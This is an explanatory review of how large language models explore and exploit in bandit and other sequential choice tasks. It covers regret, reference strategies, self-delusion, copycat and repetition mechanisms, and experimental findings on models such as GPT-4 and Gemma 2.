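# Decision biases of large language models in sequential choice tasks

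## How a language model makes one choice after another

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers increasingly use these models to take actions as well as answer questions, such as searching the web, editing files, recommending products or steering a character through a game. Much of this work consists of sequential choice tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly and each result can inform later choices. Someone new to a town faces such a task when picking restaurants. Some visits are exploration, or choosing in order to learn about the options, while others are exploitation, or choosing the option that looks best so far.

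Language models often make systematic errors in handling this balance. They settle on an option too early, repeat earlier actions, or favor certain words, positions or directions. Sometimes a model works out the right action in writing and then takes a different one. It is unclear how much these biases come from the training text. Most of the evidence concerns small models or models that did little reasoning before each choice.

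### The loop of prompt and action

A language model on its own cannot press a button or remember having pressed one, so a surrounding program supplies both abilities. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical prompt. It describes the model as being in a room with five buttons (red, green, blue, yellow and orange), sets the goal of maximizing total reward, and includes an instruction to reason briefly and end the answer in the form ACTION=X. It then lists the choices and rewards so far, in order (green 0.3, blue 0.1, orange −0.5, red 0.5, green 0.24), and ends with a request for the next choice.

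The model writes a few sentences and an action. The program searches that text for the required pattern, extracts the button's name, draws a reward from that button's distribution and adds a line to the record in the prompt. Then it sends the whole prompt back to the model. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) uses the same cycle to steer a simulated robot across a grid. The program checks each move, leaves the robot in place if it would hit a wall, and returns an updated map.

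Each round takes a separate call to the model, so a run of a hundred rounds takes a hundred calls. Chance makes any single run uninformative, so researchers have to repeat it many times. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), the first large bandit study of language models, needed about 200,000 calls for GPT-3.5 alone. Small decisions in the program that calls the model can also affect the results. When Schmied and colleagues' program found no valid action in the model's text, it executed a random one, so a model with sloppy formatting could appear to explore more than it did.

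The model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, are the same in round 50 as in round 1. Only the prompt changes, so the model loses any lesson that drops out of the prompt. An older approach stored lessons in the weights instead. Li, Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, adjusted the weights of the language model GPT-2 until it predicted the next action in expert demonstrations.

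In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how much a record of the latest tool call affects whether a model repeats it. They took 300 histories of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, working on tasks that require many calls to software tools, and stopped each history just before the next action. One version of each history kept the latest completed call and its result, and the other left them out. The model repeated that call in 3.3 percent of samples with the record and 48.8 percent without it. Even with the full history in the prompt, Qwen3-8B made at least one pointless repeat in 29 percent of whole runs.

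Experimenters have to decide what to show the model. Some show the raw list of rounds, while others show the average reward and number of tries for each option. Sandfuchs and colleagues showed only the current map and the one before it, because longer histories had led to looping and distraction.

### Training, written reasoning and randomness

The weights come from two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. The probability it gives to a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. Li and colleagues point out that choosing can take the same form, with the next action predicted from the sequence of earlier actions and observations. This is how a text predictor can play a game. But pretraining does nothing to make the most likely continuation the most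 rewarding one.

Post-training then adjusts the weights using instructions with example answers, human preferences, or rewards for success. Models with "Instruct" in their names have usually been trained on the first two. Reasoning models are trained further to reason at length in writing before they answer. Ordinary models also reason in writing if the prompt asks them to, which is called chain-of-thought prompting, but experiments differ greatly in how much space they allow for it. Schmied and colleagues by default gave Google's Gemma 2 models 256 tokens, about one fairly long paragraph, for reasoning and action together. Some newer models, such as the Qwen3 family, can switch extended reasoning on and off, so a model's name alone doesn't show whether an experiment used it.

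Randomness enters at the last step, when the program picks the next token. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and a setting called temperature controls how the program picks one. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token. At temperature 1, it draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran many of their tests at temperature 0 so that any exploration would have to come from the model and not from random sampling.

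Suppose a model gives the red button a probability of 98 percent in every round, regardless of earlier results. At temperature 1, it will press another button about once in 50 rounds. This is noise rather than exploration, even if the model presses a button it has not tried before. Experimenters cannot always remove this noise by lowering the temperature. Sandfuchs and colleagues set the temperature to 0.8 for the open models they ran, but OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did not let them set it and offered only a coarse choice of reasoning effort.

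### Bandits, regret and three reference strategies

The bandit is the simplest task in which an agent must choose between exploring and exploiting. The agent faces several options, called arms after the lever of a slot machine, and picks one in each round. Each arm gives a random reward whose average the agent does not know. The agent sees only the reward of the arm it picked, so its choices determine what it can learn. According to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), William Thompson proposed a solution in 1933 for allocating treatments in medical trials, and Herbert Robbins gave the problem its first definitive formulation in 1952.

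Regret measures how well an agent does. It is the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, define it after n rounds as

regret = n μ* − Σ μⱼ E[Tⱼ(n)]

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm, μⱼ that of arm j, and E[Tⱼ(n)] the expected number of times the agent picks arm j. Take the harder of the two bandits that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used. It has five arms. The best pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, while the other four pay 1 with probability 0.4. Every wrong choice costs 0.2 on average. Over 100 rounds an agent that picks at random makes about 80 wrong choices, for a regret of 16, and an agent that never finds the best arm ends at 20. Some authors divide by this worst case, so that regret runs from 0 to 1 and bandits with different payoffs become comparable.

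Auer and colleagues cite a classic result by Lai and Robbins that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so no strategy avoids it altogether. Good strategies achieve this slow growth instead of losing a constant amount every round, as bad ones do.

Studies of language models often use three reference strategies. Greedy tries each arm once, then always picks the one with the highest average reward so far. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's average, with larger bonuses for arms the agent has tried less often. In UCB1, a version by Auer and colleagues, an arm's score in round t is its mean reward plus √(2 ln t / n), where n here is the number of times the agent has tried that arm. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible values for each arm's true average, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the arm with the highest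 draw. Arms with few tries have wide ranges, so they sometimes produce the highest draw.

The strategies can differ widely on the same record. In this example, arm A has won 6 of 10 tries and arm B has won neither of its 2. With t = 12, the scores are as follows.

| Strategy | Arm A (6 of 10) | Arm B (0 of 2) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.60 | 0.00 | A |
| UCB1 | 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 | 0.00 + 1.58 = 1.58 | B |
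| UCB with bonus √(1/n) | 0.60 + 0.32 = 0.92 | 0.00 + 0.71 = 0.71 | A |
| Thompson sampling | draws centered near 0.58 | draws centered near 0.25 | A about nine times in ten |

UCB1 goes back to B because two failures are weak evidence. The third row shows the version that Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran, which replaces the growing logarithm with a fixed constant. They chose it because it tends to do well in practice. It explores far less than UCB1. If A keeps winning 60 percent of the time, this version returns to B only after A has been tried almost 90 times. When two papers both compare a model with "UCB", the comparisons may therefore use quite different standards. For Thompson sampling, the table assumes, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did, that every average between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start.

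In the five-arm bandit, the greedy algorithm permanently abandons the best arm in about 35 percent of runs because of the opening tries alone. The best arm has a 0.4 probability of giving no reward on its single opening try, and there is a 0.87 probability that at least one of the other four arms gives a reward of 1. If both happen, the best arm's average is zero, while the average of any arm that has given a reward always stays above zero. The greedy algorithm therefore never chooses the best arm again, however long the run lasts.

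A common fix, ε-greedy, picks a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise chooses as Greedy does. It eventually finds the best arm, but if ε stays constant, it keeps wasting the same share of rounds on arms that past rewards strongly indicate are worse.

### Which departures count as biases

A bias here is a systematic departure from what the task rewards. Random error also lowers reward, but it has no consistent direction and averages out over many runs. Telling the two apart requires repeating the task with the irrelevant details shuffled. If a model starts with the first button on the list far more often than chance, whichever button that is, the position is driving the choice. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) reshuffled the order of the arms at the start of every run for this reason.

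Austin and colleagues treat any influence of an arm's name as a departure from "normative reward-driven decision-making", because only the history of actions and rewards matters in a classical bandit. This standard fits experiments that assign names at random, but it is too strict when names carry real information. In one of their own scenarios, the model chooses among fields with names such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert", and a farmer who ignored those names would waste seed. An expectation about an option's reward that comes from its name or setting, rather than from results, is called a semantic prior. A correct prior saves rounds, but a misleading one causes problems if the model holds on to it after the results have contradicted it. Austin and colleagues therefore tested most kinds of names in both a helpful and a misleading arrangement.

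Short runs raise a similar difficulty for greediness, which means sticking to the best option tried so far while leaving others untried or barely tried. If only one round remains in the example of arms A and B, learning more about B has no value, and A is the better pick. UCB1 would still choose B because its formula includes the number of rounds played but not the number left. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) notes more generally that when there is no time to try every arm, a gambler does better to exploit the best of the first few. Greedy play can come close to optimal in some problems with very many arms, according to results that *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reviews and extends.

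Many experiments with language models last only 50 or 100 rounds, and the proof behind UCB1 is of little use at that scale. For the five-arm bandit, the formula of Auer and colleagues only guarantees that regret after 100 rounds will stay below about 740, when the worst possible figure is 20. In an experiment by Schmied and colleagues with 20 arms and 50 rounds, a UCB agent spent 40 percent of the run trying each arm once, and the two larger Gemma 2 models (9 and 27 billion parameters) ended with lower regret than UCB. The researchers attribute this to the short run rather than to better play by the models, which seems right. Likewise, leaving arms untried in a short run is not enough to show that a model is biased. The evidence of bias is much stronger when the model does worse than a reference strategy over the same number of rounds, or when the gap widens as the run gets longer.

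### Measures of exploration and repetition

Total reward is a poor guide to whether an agent explores. In simulations by Krishnamurthy and colleagues with 200 rounds of the five-arm bandit, Greedy and Thompson sampling had nearly the same median reward, 0.60 and 0.59 on a scale where always picking the best arm scores about 1. But in 47 percent of its runs, Greedy never chose the best arm in the second half. The median didn't reveal these failures because Greedy scored well in its lucky runs. Researchers therefore look at the choices themselves.

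Action coverage is the share of available actions that the agent has tried at least once. In the prompt with the five colored buttons, it is 80 percent because the agent has not pressed yellow. Coverage that stops rising early is a sign of greediness. But coverage does not show how well the agent has tested an arm. In the example of A and B, it is already 100 percent, although the agent has tried B only twice.

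A run has a suffix failure from round t if the agent never chooses the best arm from that round to the end, a fault that coverage does not detect. Researchers usually set t at the halfway point and report the share of runs that fail. Over 100 rounds of the five-arm bandit, the share was 48 percent for Greedy, 2 percent for UCB and 1 percent for Thompson sampling. An agent that picks at random would almost never fail this way, so a low share does not prove good play. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also check for the opposite fault, in which an agent spreads its choices evenly to the end and never acts on what it has learned. They also count how often an agent picks the arm with the best average so far. UCB did so in 76 percent of rounds and Thompson sampling in 62 percent, so frequent greedy choices are normal in a strategy that explores well.

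The entropy of choices measures how spread out an agent's choices are. If pᵢ is the probability of choosing action i, entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero for an agent certain to take one action, and about 3.3 bits for one equally likely to take any of ten. Schmied and colleagues use it to test whether a model becomes more certain of an action merely because the action appears many times in the record. Entropy doesn't depend on reward, so a low value late in a run may mean that the agent has found the best action or that it is stuck on a bad one.

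In tasks other than bandits, agents sometimes repeat a short series of actions without making progress, which is called an action loop. Chen and colleagues define the loop rate as the share of runs in which the agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical details and gets an identical result. This measure suits tasks such as searching a folder or reading a map, where looking again reveals nothing new, but not bandits, where a second win from the same arm is further evidence about its average reward.

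Other studies count loops differently, so their figures are not interchangeable. The Loop Ratio in *TIDE* (2026) is the share of all actions that immediately repeat a circuit the agent has just completed. An agent that repeats one search in a run of 100 steps counts fully toward the loop rate but may add nothing to the Loop Ratio. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) counts any series of three or more actions that occurs twice in a trial, even if the agent made progress in between, so a robot that walks down two similar corridors could be counted as looping.

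## Why learning to predict text could distort choices

A model can predict an expert's actions as well as possible and still choose badly when it acts on those predictions, because an expert's actions reveal something about what the expert knows and the model's own actions do not. Systems that learn by imitation also tend to copy the previous action, and language models tend to continue any repetition already in the text. Either tendency would make a model repeat its earlier choices in a sequential choice task. But researchers have trained models to explore well through prediction alone, so much depends on what the training data contain.

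### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Suppose a model learns from records of people choosing between two buttons, A and B. One button pays better. The authors of the records know which one and press it 90 percent of the time, but the records never mention it. Anyone who sees such an author press A should conclude that A is probably better. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises from 0.5 to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

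and a second press of A raises it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

Now the model plays with no information about the buttons, and its random first press is A. This press goes into the record, and the model predicts the next one as if a knowledgeable author had made the first. The table compares this naive predictor with one that does not use its own presses as evidence, with no reward shown to either.

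| Presses of A so far | Naive: chance that A is better | Naive: chance of pressing A next | Corrected: chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning actions set from outside that carry no information about hidden causes. Let θ stand for the hidden fact (which button is better), a for the action and o for its result. The two ways of updating are

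naive: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

corrected: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The corrected formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that a knowledgeable author would have taken the action, so an agent can learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. Ortega and colleagues show that choosing with this formula amounts to Thompson sampling, so a model that could apply it would explore well.

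Rewards don't always lead the naive predictor to the best arm. Ortega and colleagues simulated a five-arm bandit in which the expert picks the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the other four 10 percent. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Of three naive runs of 20 rounds, one settled on the best arm. Another never tried it and chose the same wrong arm 19 times, and the third chose one wrong arm 14 times and the best arm once. All three corrected runs chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds.

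Six short runs are weak evidence, but the arithmetic explains the failures. Each press of an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best arm rather than any given other by 6, because an expert is six times as likely to press the best arm as a given inferior one. Getting no reward divides those odds by only 3, so a press that earns nothing still doubles them.

Self-delusion would lead a model to favor the action it has taken most often, even if that action has yielded low rewards. Several bandit experiments have measured this tendency, called frequency bias. It differs from greediness because a greedy agent would drop an arm once its average reward fell below another's.

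The size of the effect depends on what the writers of the training text knew but left out. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the observations already reveal the hidden fact, and more when they are ambiguous. Bandit prompts are designed not to reveal which arm is best. But they usually describe a player who doesn't know either, and a good text predictor could use that description to treat the early presses as guesses. The theory does not establish how well real language models distinguish such guesses from informed choices.

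Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, produced self-delusion in a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The model played a game in which it tried to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five varied between games. The training records came from players who knew the whole code, so whenever they flipped one of those five switches, the new setting was right. The model learned to expect its own flips to be right too. The gap between its predictions and the actual outcomes, measured by KL divergence, was 1.39. After further training on its own games, labeled with their true outcomes, the gap fell to 0.18. Its rate of opening the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, so the retraining mainly corrected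 its expectations.

Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model or more of the same data would not remove self-delusion, since even a perfect predictor would have it. Training on the model's own outputs can remove it, and post-training with human feedback includes such training. Chat models may therefore suffer less from self-delusion than models that have only been pretrained, but Douglas and colleagues did not test full-scale language models. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) studies the underlying problem in imitation when the expert knows only part of the hidden information.

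Douglas and colleagues also describe an error in how a model accounts for its own future actions. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. If the training records come from players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners opened with a heart, because few players who opened with a diamond went on to play two more. A model that continues the record of a winning game will therefore open with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would have played the remaining diamonds correctly if it had opened with one.

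Exploration could decrease in the same way. Trying an unfamiliar arm is useful only if the agent later uses what it learns. A model that learned from players who rarely used what they learned would undervalue exploration and look greedy.

### Copying the previous action

Researchers who train cars and robots by imitation have run into a simpler failure. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the copycat problem. When a driver waits at a red light and sets off on green, the recorded actions are a long series of "brake" followed by a long series of "throttle". A system that always repeats the previous action predicts every step correctly except the one where the light changes. It scores very well in training, but on the road it would keep braking after the light turned green.

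Wen and colleagues propose that the problem arises when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can work out the previous action from its input. They tested this on six simulated robot tasks, using small neural networks that learned to imitate experts from the current and previous observations. A separate program then predicted each robot's next action from its last nine. In all six tasks, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the experts'. For a walking robot, the prediction error was about 80 percent lower. One such robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended, and some running robots never started to move. More predictable imitators tended to earn less reward.

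Wen and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which a longer history improved the prediction of expert actions but reduced the reward. Better prediction therefore does not automatically bring better choices. In driving research, *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still calls this problem a significant challenge. One remedy it describes is to hide the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

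Training text would satisfy the first condition wherever it describes people who carry on with what they are doing. A bandit prompt that lists every past action satisfies the second. The copycat account predicts that a model will repeat its latest action and react late when circumstances change. Self-delusion gives every past press equal weight, so its predictions can differ. If a model has pressed A four times and then B once, without any reward, copying the last action makes B more likely next, while self-delusion makes A more likely.

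Wen and colleagues' experiments did not involve language models. A visible record also does not always lead to copying. In Chen and colleagues' tool-use experiment, Qwen3-8B repeated its latest call far less often when the prompt included that call. A model that has learned what a completed call looks like can use the record to go on to the next step.

### Repetition that reinforces itself

Language models also repeat ordinary sentences, and each copy makes another more likely. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this in a model with 750 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They repeated 1,000 sentences from each of three sources up to 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in each copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of the tokens. Further copies raised the probabilities toward a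 ceiling, even when the sentences were strings of random words. The rise was fastest for sentences to which the model already gave a high probability.

People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. It happened in only 0.02 percent of cases in the collection Xu and colleagues used, so the model was not just matching the frequency of such repeats. They suggest that it learned a shortcut, which is to copy whatever followed a phrase the last time it appeared. This is often useful because names and set phrases recur.

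The record of a bandit run is unusually repetitive, with nearly the same line in every round. A model that copies repeated text would be more likely to choose an action the more often it appears in the record, whatever reward the action earned. Self-delusion, in which the model treats earlier choices as expert advice, would produce the same bias, so we can't identify the mechanism from this frequency bias alone. Telling the model that a coin toss decided the earlier choices could separate the two, because it should remove any reason to treat those choices as expert advice while leaving the repeated text in place.

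Repetition has also returned in newer models that reason at length. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters and counted a response as looping if the same long phrase appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the output of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, looped in 76 percent of responses. The 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 percent. These loops occurred in written reasoning and need not lead to repeated actions.

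Their explanation also applies to choices. Suppose 70 percent of moves in the training text go forward and 30 percent go back, and the model cannot identify the right step among five possible forward steps. Its best prediction gives each forward step a probability of 14 percent. Going back is then the most likely action, and at temperature 0 the program selects it every time. Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on a maze-like task with these proportions and saw such loops at low temperature. Raising the temperature reduced the looping, but the paths stayed longer than necessary because the models still gave too little probability to the right step.

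A bandit task can have the same structure, because the probability of trying something new is split among several untried arms while the probability of repeating a familiar choice falls on one arm. At temperature 0, the setting Krishnamurthy and colleagues used for many of their tests, a model always picks the most probable arm. It might therefore never explore, even if the untried arms together have most of the probability.

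Pipis and colleagues also found that small errors in a transformer's probabilities tend to recur at similar decision points. When several actions are equally good, a small error in favor of one can repeatedly decide the choice. The rounds of a bandit task are similar decision points, so these errors could produce a lasting preference for one button even if the rewards don't favor it.

Uncertainty may make repetition worse. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reviews evidence that models resort to repetition when their predictions are uncertain, and that smaller models do so more. In a bandit, uncertainty is greatest in the first rounds, when exploration is most useful. Past mistakes in the prompt can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma 3 12B sustained a long task for longer when its prompt included only the most recent turns. That task needed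 no older information, but an agent in a bandit would lose part of its evidence if earlier turns were removed.

It is unclear how much repetition comes from the training text and how much from the network. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) found that models of similar size trained on the same text can still differ in repetition.

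### Learning to explore by prediction

A model trained to predict can still learn to explore. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained transformers to explore by showing them how other programs learned. They first ran a reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves by trial and error, on many separate tasks and saved its whole history of observations, actions and rewards. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the algorithm improves over time, the transformer can predict its later actions only by predicting the improvement. At test time, the transformer learns a new task from the history in its input, while its weights stay fixed.

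Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on histories generated by UCB on a ten-arm bandit. In training, the rewards were usually under odd-numbered arms, but the transformer did nearly as well as UCB even in a test where they were usually under even-numbered arms. The researchers then trained the same kind of model only on expert records, which left out the learning phase. This model did much worse on the bandit and failed to explore in most of their other tasks, such as finding an invisible goal in a dark room. Both models had the same training objective, so the difference came from the data.

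The record also had to be long enough to show the algorithm improving. In the navigation tasks, near-optimal learning appeared only when the input covered two to four complete attempts.

Laskin and colleagues demonstrated their method by experiment. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, later proved that a transformer trained this way will closely imitate an algorithm, provided it can represent that algorithm and has enough training data. The imitation error also grows with the mismatch between the algorithm that collected the records and the one that supplied the actions to predict, but in Algorithm Distillation these are the same. The proof covers only how closely the transformer imitates the algorithm, so a transformer trained on the histories of a greedy algorithm should also be greedy.

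In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on correct answers rather than on learning histories. They generated many five-arm bandits with random average rewards. For each bandit, they produced a record of choices and rewards, often a poor one, and labeled it with the arm that was truly best. The transformer learned to predict this label from the record.

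The model was not trained to explore, but it matched UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 rounds because it outputs the probability that each arm is the best, given past choices and rewards. Drawing an arm from those probabilities is Thompson sampling, which explores most when there is little evidence.

The method can outperform the algorithm that produced its training records. In one experiment, the arms shared hidden features, so testing one gave information about others. The records came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. The transformer learned to use the structure and had clearly lower regret than that version, close to the regret of an algorithm designed to use it.

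The guarantee for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer rests on three assumptions:

- The model fits its training distribution exactly.
- The training tasks cover the test tasks. If no test task is more than C times as common in testing as in training, the bound on average regret grows in proportion to C and, apart from logarithmic factors, with the square root of the number of rounds.
- The actions in the records depend only on what the records show. Lee and colleagues call this compliance.

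Compliance prevents self-delusion. If an action depends only on the visible record, its probability is the same whichever arm is best, so the term P(a | θ) cancels and the naive and corrected formulas agree. UCB histories also meet this condition, but records made by someone who already knows the best arm do not.

Lee and colleagues trained another version of their model on records that included extra presses of the best arm by such an expert. When this version was given fixed records of others' choices, its own choices resembled those of an algorithm that penalizes arms with few tries, the reverse of UCB. This made sense in that setting because an arm chosen often was more likely to be good. Lee and colleagues do not connect this to self-delusion, but the same inference would mislead a model reading a record of its own guesses.

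Pretraining text contains both kinds of record. A recipe usually comes from someone who already knows what works, while a forum thread about a broken printer may list every failed attempt before the one that succeeded. Web text also lacks labels for the best action, and no one has selected it to cover the tasks a language model will later face. The guarantees therefore do not carry over to ordinary language models, and only experiments on those models and their training data can show which kind of record influences them more.

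## How much models explore in bandit experiments

Language models from 2023 explored poorly in bandit experiments. Newer models are better at reading a record of past rewards, but several still try too few options, and at least one settles on an option after too little testing. The first evidence comes from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who in 2024 tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, none of which is a reasoning model.

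### The one prompt that worked for GPT-4

Their main test was the five-arm bandit with payoff probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2. They varied five features of the prompt:

- The model pressed colored buttons or picked advertisements to show to users.
- The instructions were neutral or hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation.
- The record was a raw list of rounds or a summary with each arm's average reward and number of tries.
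- The model answered with one arm or with a probability for every arm.
- It answered at once or reasoned in writing first.

Two options for each of five features make 32 prompts. The basic prompt described the arms as buttons, gave neutral instructions and a raw list of past rounds, and asked for an immediate answer naming one arm. GPT-4 played 20 runs of 500 rounds with this prompt at temperature 0. In more than 60 percent of the runs, it chose the best arm a handful of times and then never again, which is called a suffix failure. In most of the other runs, it found the best arm early and stayed with it. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 had suffix failures at least as often as the greedy algorithm.

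The table gives some of GPT-4's results over 100 rounds, with ten runs per prompt. Evenness is the share of rounds that went to the least-used arm, multiplied by five so that a perfectly even spread scores 1.

| Prompt or strategy | Suffix failures | Rounds on the arm with the best average | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 52% | 0.03 |
| Basic plus hint | 70% | 59% | 0.05 |
| Basic plus summary | 60% | 99% | 0.07 |
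| Hint, summary, request for reasoning | 30% | 93% | 0.09 |
| Hint, summary, repeated request for reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Basic, answer in probabilities | 0% | 45% | 0.41 |
| UCB | 2% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% | 0.28 |

GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when only the opening instructions asked for it, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated the request at the end of the prompt. Only this prompt succeeded, and with it GPT-4 switched arms often, much as Thompson sampling does.

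Asking for probabilities also prevented suffix failures, because the program then drew an arm at random according to the probabilities the model gave. But GPT-4 kept spreading its choices across the arms without narrowing them down, which greatly reduced its reward in runs of 200 rounds.

On an easier bandit with four arms and a gap of 0.5, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures with most prompts, even though it nearly always chose the arm with the best average. Greedy play does well when the rewards quickly make the best arm clear, so good results on an easy bandit can hide a lack of exploration.

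### What the summary changed

A model given a raw list of past results has to calculate each arm's average itself. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) tested exploitation separately from exploration. In the simplest test, a model received a finished record of a five-arm bandit and had to name the arm with the highest average so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the record was long or the top two averages were close. The reasoning model GPT-5-mini got every case right. Harris and Slivkins see this as a partial explanation of the 2024 failures, in which GPT-4 also had to calculate the averages before it could compare the arms.

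With the summary, GPT-4 did not have to do those sums, but that alone did not make it explore. When it had the summary but gave no written reasoning, it could see which arm was ahead and chose that arm in 99 percent of rounds, yet it stopped choosing the best arm in six of ten runs. In the successful prompt, the hint and the reasoning probably led it to retry arms it had tried only a few times. However, Krishnamurthy and colleagues could not easily separate the effects of the five features, because each effect depended on the other features.

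They isolated the effect of the summary in one larger comparison, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each version. Both versions included the hint and the repeated request for reasoning. Suffix failures occurred in about five runs with the raw list (12 percent) and one with the summary (3 percent). If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in five. GPT-4 also tried its least-used arm about 12 times per run with the summary and about 4 times without it, which is further evidence of a real change. The extra exploration came with a lower median reward over the 200 rounds (0.54 with the summary, 0.65 without it).

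### Greediness and frequency bias in Gemma 2

Schmied and colleagues counted how many arms a model tries at least once. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 64 bandits of 50 rounds each. With ten arms and brief written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40 percent of the arms on average, and the two larger ones tried 65 percent. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25 percent. The models stopped trying new arms after roughly ten of the 50 rounds. With 20 arms, the larger models tried 45 percent.

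An untried arm may be the best one. If the models could not tell in advance which arms were good, 65 percent coverage means they never tried the best arm in up to about a third of runs.

To measure frequency bias, Schmied and colleagues wrote records of choices in a ten-arm bandit. Each record began with random choices and then repeated the last one up to 100 times. They asked the model for its next choice and classified it as the most frequent action, the best-rewarded action among those already tried, or anything else. Gemma 2 2B chose the most frequent action 96 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the 27B model. Even with no more than ten repeats in the record, the 2B model chose it about 70 percent of the time. The 27B model's choices became less certain as the number of repeats increased.

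But the 27B model mostly chose the best-rewarded action it had already tried, so it was greedy rather than biased toward frequent actions. This is probably because overcoming the two biases takes different skills. A model can avoid copying the most common action in the record if it has some ability to connect actions with their rewards, which the larger model seems to have. But to explore, it also has to treat missing information about an arm as a reason to try it. Being better at reading past rewards isn't enough for this, because an untried arm has no rewards to read.

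Two other results fit this explanation. GPT-4 became almost perfectly greedy once it had a summary. When Schmied and colleagues had a program try every arm once at the start, Gemma 2 27B nearly matched UCB, so it could use evidence about arms that it would not have gathered alone. The same model often took the greedy action even after correctly working out in writing that UCB would choose another, so lack of knowledge is not the whole problem either.

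Schmied and colleagues suggest that frequency bias comes from pretraining, like the copycat problem in imitation learning. Gemma 2 27B was also pretrained but mostly lost the bias, so pretraining doesn't make it inevitable.

The figures of 96 and 14 percent come from tests on artificial records, and a model playing freely might never repeat one action 100 times. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had already found that single decisions depend heavily on how the record was produced. In their tests, even UCB chose the least-tried arm in 46 percent of cases after random play and in 9 percent after its own play. The coverage results come from free play, so they are better evidence of how Gemma 2 behaves over a whole run.

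### Choosing from very large sets of options

Trying every arm once is impossible when there are thousands. Language models have an advantage here because they often have information about the options before any reward arrives. Harris and Slivkins tested this by prompting a model once for a short list of candidates, then running the bandit algorithm UCB1 for 1,000 rounds with only those candidates as arms.

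In one task, the options were 1,682 films and the rewards came from the ratings of 943 real users. Ten-film lists from Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5, which are not reasoning models, scored 735 and 672, while ten random films scored 570. With 19-film lists, both models scored about 675, and a list with one film from each genre scored 617.

In another task, GPT-4o read a research paper's abstract and proposed titles. The reward was similarity to the real title. In six physics and mathematics categories, its lists of five titles scored between 0.68 and 0.83. An algorithm that picked relevant and varied titles from other papers scored about 0.4 to 0.5.

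These are good results, but they show a different ability from the one that bandit experiments test. The model made its suggestions before seeing any rewards, and UCB1 did all the exploring afterward. The suggestions worked because film titles and abstracts carry meaning. A model that proposes good candidates might still stop choosing the best one after a single bad result.

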